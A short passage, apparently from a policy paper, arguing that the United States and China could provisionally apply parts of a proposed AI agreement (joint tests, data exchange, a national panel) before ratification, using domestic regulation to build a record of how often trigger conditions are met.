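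Slow ratification hurt the test ban. Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, governments can agree to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before they ratify it. The United States and China could start with the joint tests and data exchange, and leave the pause until ratification. They could also start with domestic regulation, which Lifland and colleagues suggest might come before international coordination. Most of articles 1 to 4 would work as national law with a national panel. A government that had applied the procedure to its own companies for a year would know how often the trigger conditions were met, and could bring that record to the negotiations.
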